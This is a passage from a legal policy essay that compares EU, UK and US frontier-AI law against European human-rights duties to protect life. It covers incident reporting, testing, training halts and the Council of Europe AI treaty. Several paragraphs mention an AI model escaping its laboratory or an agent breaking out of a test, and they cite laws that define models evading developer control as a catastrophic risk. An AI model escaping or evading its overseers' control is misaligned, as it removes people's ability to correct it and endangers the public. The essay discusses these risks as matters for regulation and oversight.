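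Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It is less clear whether the Commission has the means to use these powers well. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The July amendment requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources but sets no figure.

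According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the two incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, by the professional association IAPP, reads this as placing such models outside the Act altogether.

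Article 55 counts against that reading because it expressly mentions risks that stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also explains that the rules can apply to a model used only inside a company, if the company needs it to provide a service to others or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. These arguments are stronger for a model that the company later sells or already uses in its business than for an experimental model that escapes before anyone outside the laboratory has heard of it. Such an escape is one of the dangers that critics of AI fear most.

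Ćemalović (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) as an Existential Threat*, concludes that EU law offers no applicable framework for an existential threat from AI. He is right that no part of the Act is dedicated to one. But his conclusion is too strong for models already on the market, because "systemic risk" includes harm to public safety and to society as a whole, and the Code names loss of control.

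### The United Kingdom

The government created the AI Security Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has no statute of its own and can test a company's model only if the company agrees. Anthropic reportedly decided to withhold its latest model, which shows the limits of this arrangement.

The British government has known for some time that it might need an AI law. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, it said it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called in September for such a bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

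Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 already requires employers to conduct their business, so far as is reasonably practicable, without exposing the public to risks to health or safety. An inspector can issue a prohibition notice to stop an activity that involves a risk of serious personal injury. In principle, this could apply to an AI laboratory in London. But Parliament wrote the Act with workplaces such as factories in mind, and the State's duty requires rules that suit the special features of each dangerous activity. An inspector would also need to show how a model on a server could injure someone, and would probably depend on the institute or the company for the evidence.

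### The United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies that trained models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report the training and their safety test results to the US government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Federal agencies can still apply general laws, such as the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. A federal testing centre also works with companies under voluntary agreements.

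California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it places most of its duties on developers that exceed the same training threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction or evade their developer's control. Developers must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

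Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The legislature's original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban but provided for a new oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

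Both laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute. A court would have to find the statute unlawful, or Congress would have to pass a law that overrides it, which is called pre-emption.

### The three systems against the Court's list

The table sets these laws beside the elements of the Court's list. New York's entries describe the law that takes effect in January 2027.

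| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | No licence | No licence | No federal or state licence |
| Setting up | Developer must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk | No duty to notify | Federal: none since January 2025. California and New York: large developers must publish a safety framework |
| Operation | Developer must assess and reduce systemic risks | General health and safety law | Federal: no specific duty. California and New York: developer must follow its own framework |
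| Security | Developer must protect the model and its hardware | No specific duty | California and New York: framework must cover protection against theft of the model |
| Supervision | AI Office can demand access and evaluate models | AI Security Institute tests with the company's consent | Federal: voluntary testing. California: no inspectors. New York: new oversight office |
| Public information | Summary of training data; most safety documents go only to the regulator | No specific duty; the institute publishes research | California and New York: published framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
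| Error-finding and incident reporting | Reports without undue delay; Code sets 2 to 15 days | No specific duty | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York: 72 hours |
| Investigation and penalties | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; national criminal law for deaths | Coroners, public inquiries and general criminal law | California: up to $1 million per violation. New York: up to $1 million, then $3 million |

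The European Union has the strongest supervision and by far the largest fines. California's maximum for one violation would be 0.002 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year. But California does better on the public's right to information, to which the Court gave particular weight. A Californian can read a developer's safety framework, while the AI Act treats most of what a developer tells the AI Office as confidential. There are good reasons to keep some of this information secret, such as instructions that would help someone misuse a model, but they do not justify withholding the basic conclusion of a safety test.

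The table does not show that incident reporting rules can miss failures that harm nobody. The Court wanted procedures that find shortcomings and errors, preferably before anyone dies. But the AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm that results, and under California's law an escape from human control generally counts only if it causes death or injury. An agent that breaks out of a test without harming anyone may therefore go unreported, unless it also breaches a company's security in a way that the Code covers. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they reveal the same faults as crashes without the deaths.

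### A European treaty on AI

The Council of Europe has also adopted a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) recorded signatures from eleven member States, the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Uruguay and Israel, but no ratifications.

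The treaty regulates companies only indirectly. Each State must "address risks and impacts" from private AI activities, either by applying the treaty's principles to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Under the official commentary, these can include voluntary measures. An early draft would have covered private developers directly, set levels of risk, banned some systems and let national supervisors ban others. The negotiators dropped all of this, and Stoyanova could not establish why because the negotiations were confidential.

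She does not think the absence of fixed risk levels makes the treaty weaker than the AI Act. The Act's "high-risk" category has vague exceptions, such as one for systems that perform only a "narrow procedural task", so a company may be able to argue that its system is exempt. The treaty requires measures that increase with the severity and probability of harm. That would suit an unlikely catastrophe better than the Osman test, which takes little account of severity. But the treaty still leaves each government to decide how much effort is enough for a given risk.

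The treaty also requires AI activities to be consistent with human rights law, but it creates no new human rights. A State therefore could not use the treaty to justify doing less than the right to life requires. If voluntary testing satisfied the treaty but left a known and serious danger uncontrolled, the State could still breach Article 2 of the Convention.

The treaty could influence the Strasbourg judges even if few States ratify it. In *Öneryıldız* they cited the Lugano Convention as evidence of European opinion when only nine States had signed it. A claimant could cite the AI treaty in the same way to show that European governments accept a duty to manage risks from private AI companies. The treaty would be less useful for showing that governments accept a duty to license those companies.

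The Council of Europe's handbook on AI and human rights similarly advises that protecting people from foreseeable risks may require specific legal rules, sanctions and practical steps, including against private companies. It also quotes *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), a case about police storage of DNA, in which the Court said that a State claiming a "pioneer role" in new technologies bears "special responsibility" for striking the right balance. The United Kingdom has presented itself as a leader in AI and AI safety. But *S. and Marper* concerned the State's own use of a technology, so a claimant would have to persuade the Court to extend the principle to a private industry.

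### Which gaps a court would probably accept

None of the three systems requires a licence, although licensing comes first on the Court's list. That omission alone is probably within the State's discretion. The Court usually asks whether the State's measures as a whole protect people, and in the Austrian fossil fuel case it refused to recognise a right to one particular measure. A State that chooses not to license must still have some other way to stop a dangerous project in time. Notification, testing and recall could do that for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but not for one published for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies. The case for a check before release is therefore much stronger for downloadable models.

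An EU member State such as France would have a good defence in a case about a model already on the market. The AI Act covers most of the Court's list, and the EU adopted it after long study and debate. France could also rely on *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), in which the Court held that it would generally presume that a State had respected the Convention if it only did what EU law required. A claimant can rebut this presumption by showing that the protection was manifestly deficient, and it does not cover matters that France still controls, such as emergency planning and the investigation of deaths. The best arguments against France would concern the uncertain position of unreleased models and the AI Office's small staff. Staffing matters because rules also have to be enforced. In the Vladivostok case, the river was still full of rubbish despite orders that were adequate on paper in several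 respects.

The United Kingdom is in a weaker position. Unlike the authorities at Tyrnauz, who were totally inactive, it has built one of the world's leading institutes for testing AI. The Court accepted in the Maltese asbestos case that practical measures can sometimes make up for the lack of a suitable law. But Malta lost partly because its general workplace rules did not deal with asbestos specifically, and British law does not deal with frontier AI specifically either. The institute is good at finding dangers but has no power to act on them. Its directors have told the government that existing safety methods have significant limitations, so the government could hardly argue that voluntary cooperation was enough. In my view, the UK would be more likely than France to lose on the framework duty, if a claimant with victim status could bring the case.

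The relevant treaty for the United States is the Covenant, which extends to every part of a federal State. The Human Rights Committee should therefore count the laws of California and New York in the country's favour, especially since several leading developers have their headquarters in California. California also has a documented reason for choosing a milder law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, partly because it regulated models by their size without considering how people would use them. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 report influenced SB 53. This resembles how the British government developed its policy on night flights at Heathrow.

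The federal government's record is harder to defend. It removed a reporting duty and has tried to weaken the state laws that partly replaced it. Wanting one national rule instead of fifty different ones is a good reason to override state law if the national rule protects people. If Congress or the courts removed the state laws and nothing replaced them, the country would come close to the total inaction for which governments lost earlier cases, and would have done so deliberately.

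### The measures hardest to leave out

A government is most open to challenge for rejecting a measure that is easy to carry out, recommended by experts and already used by another government. A duty to report incidents meets all three conditions. The EU, California and New York have each adopted one, and a company that has already investigated an incident needs little extra effort to describe it to a regulator. The UK could impose such a duty before deciding how dangerous AI is, and the reports would help it decide. If an accident killed people after a similar failure had gone unreported, the lack of a reporting duty would closely resemble the failure to set up observation posts at Tyrnauz.

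Outside testing is harder to arrange, because it needs skilled staff and access to valuable secrets. The UK already has most of what it needs, since it employs the testers, but it lets each company decide whether they may examine a model. A short act making access compulsory would end this odd arrangement. Although testing cannot prove that a model is safe, it can sometimes show that one is dangerous. The government would then have the specific knowledge that triggers the operational duty.

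The power to halt a training run is the most contested of these measures, and none of the three systems clearly provides it. The European Commission can withdraw a model from the market, but a model still in training is not yet on it. Stopping a run for several months could cost a company a great deal of money. But just having the power puts little burden on the State, and regulators of factories and aircraft have similar powers that they rarely use. A claimant would do better to argue that the State had no means of stopping any project in an emergency than that it should have stopped a particular one.

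Some industry leaders now support such measures. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines federal legislation that would require frontier companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

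David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. The concern is serious because a large company can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a small rival can, and a compulsory wait might help the leading company stay ahead. Politicians should therefore be wary of letting Anthropic or any other developer write the tests or choose the testers.

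The objection is much less useful as a defence to a human rights claim. A company may profit from a safety rule that also saves lives, and a judge cannot tell from the company's motive whether the rule would work. Revenue thresholds like California's can exempt small companies, although a small company could also build something dangerous. A government also cannot easily claim that outside testing would impose an impossible burden on the industry when the head of a leading company has proposed it.

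### Rules that come too early or drive companies away

A government could reasonably reply that it is too soon for detailed rules. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe, so a law might require expensive paperwork that protects no one. The law might also become outdated, since a threshold based on computing power will miss a dangerous model if developers learn to build one with less. Stoyanova reports that the study that led to the Council of Europe's treaty preferred broad principles for similar reasons, namely that detailed obligations could be premature and rigid regulation could obstruct innovation. The EU's postponed rules show that the problem is real, since the legislature had set deadlines before the technical standards existed.

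This is a good argument against prescribing a particular safety technique, but a poor one against requiring reporting and testing, which do not depend on knowing the right technique and would help regulators find it. Legislators can also plan for rules to become outdated. The AI Act lets the Commission change its computing threshold without a new act, and the Heathrow scheme had to be reviewed every five years. A State that waits should be able to say what it is waiting for and what it is doing to find out. The UK can partly do this, because its institute does the research, but the UK has not explained why it cannot require companies to cooperate with that research in the meantime.

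Whether a rule would drive AI development abroad depends on what triggers it. Article 2 of the AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A developer cannot escape the Act by moving from Paris to Texas unless it gives up its European customers. Some companies might do so, or release their best models later in Europe than elsewhere. Europeans would then lose some of the benefits, which is different from losing control of the companies altogether.

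A power to halt training is more vulnerable to companies relocating, because it applies where the work takes place. If the UK alone adopted it, Google DeepMind might move its largest projects to another country, and people in Britain would face much the same danger with less influence over it. The government could rely on this argument if it had evidence that companies would move, but that evidence would not excuse it from requiring companies to report incidents, since few would leave London to avoid doing so.
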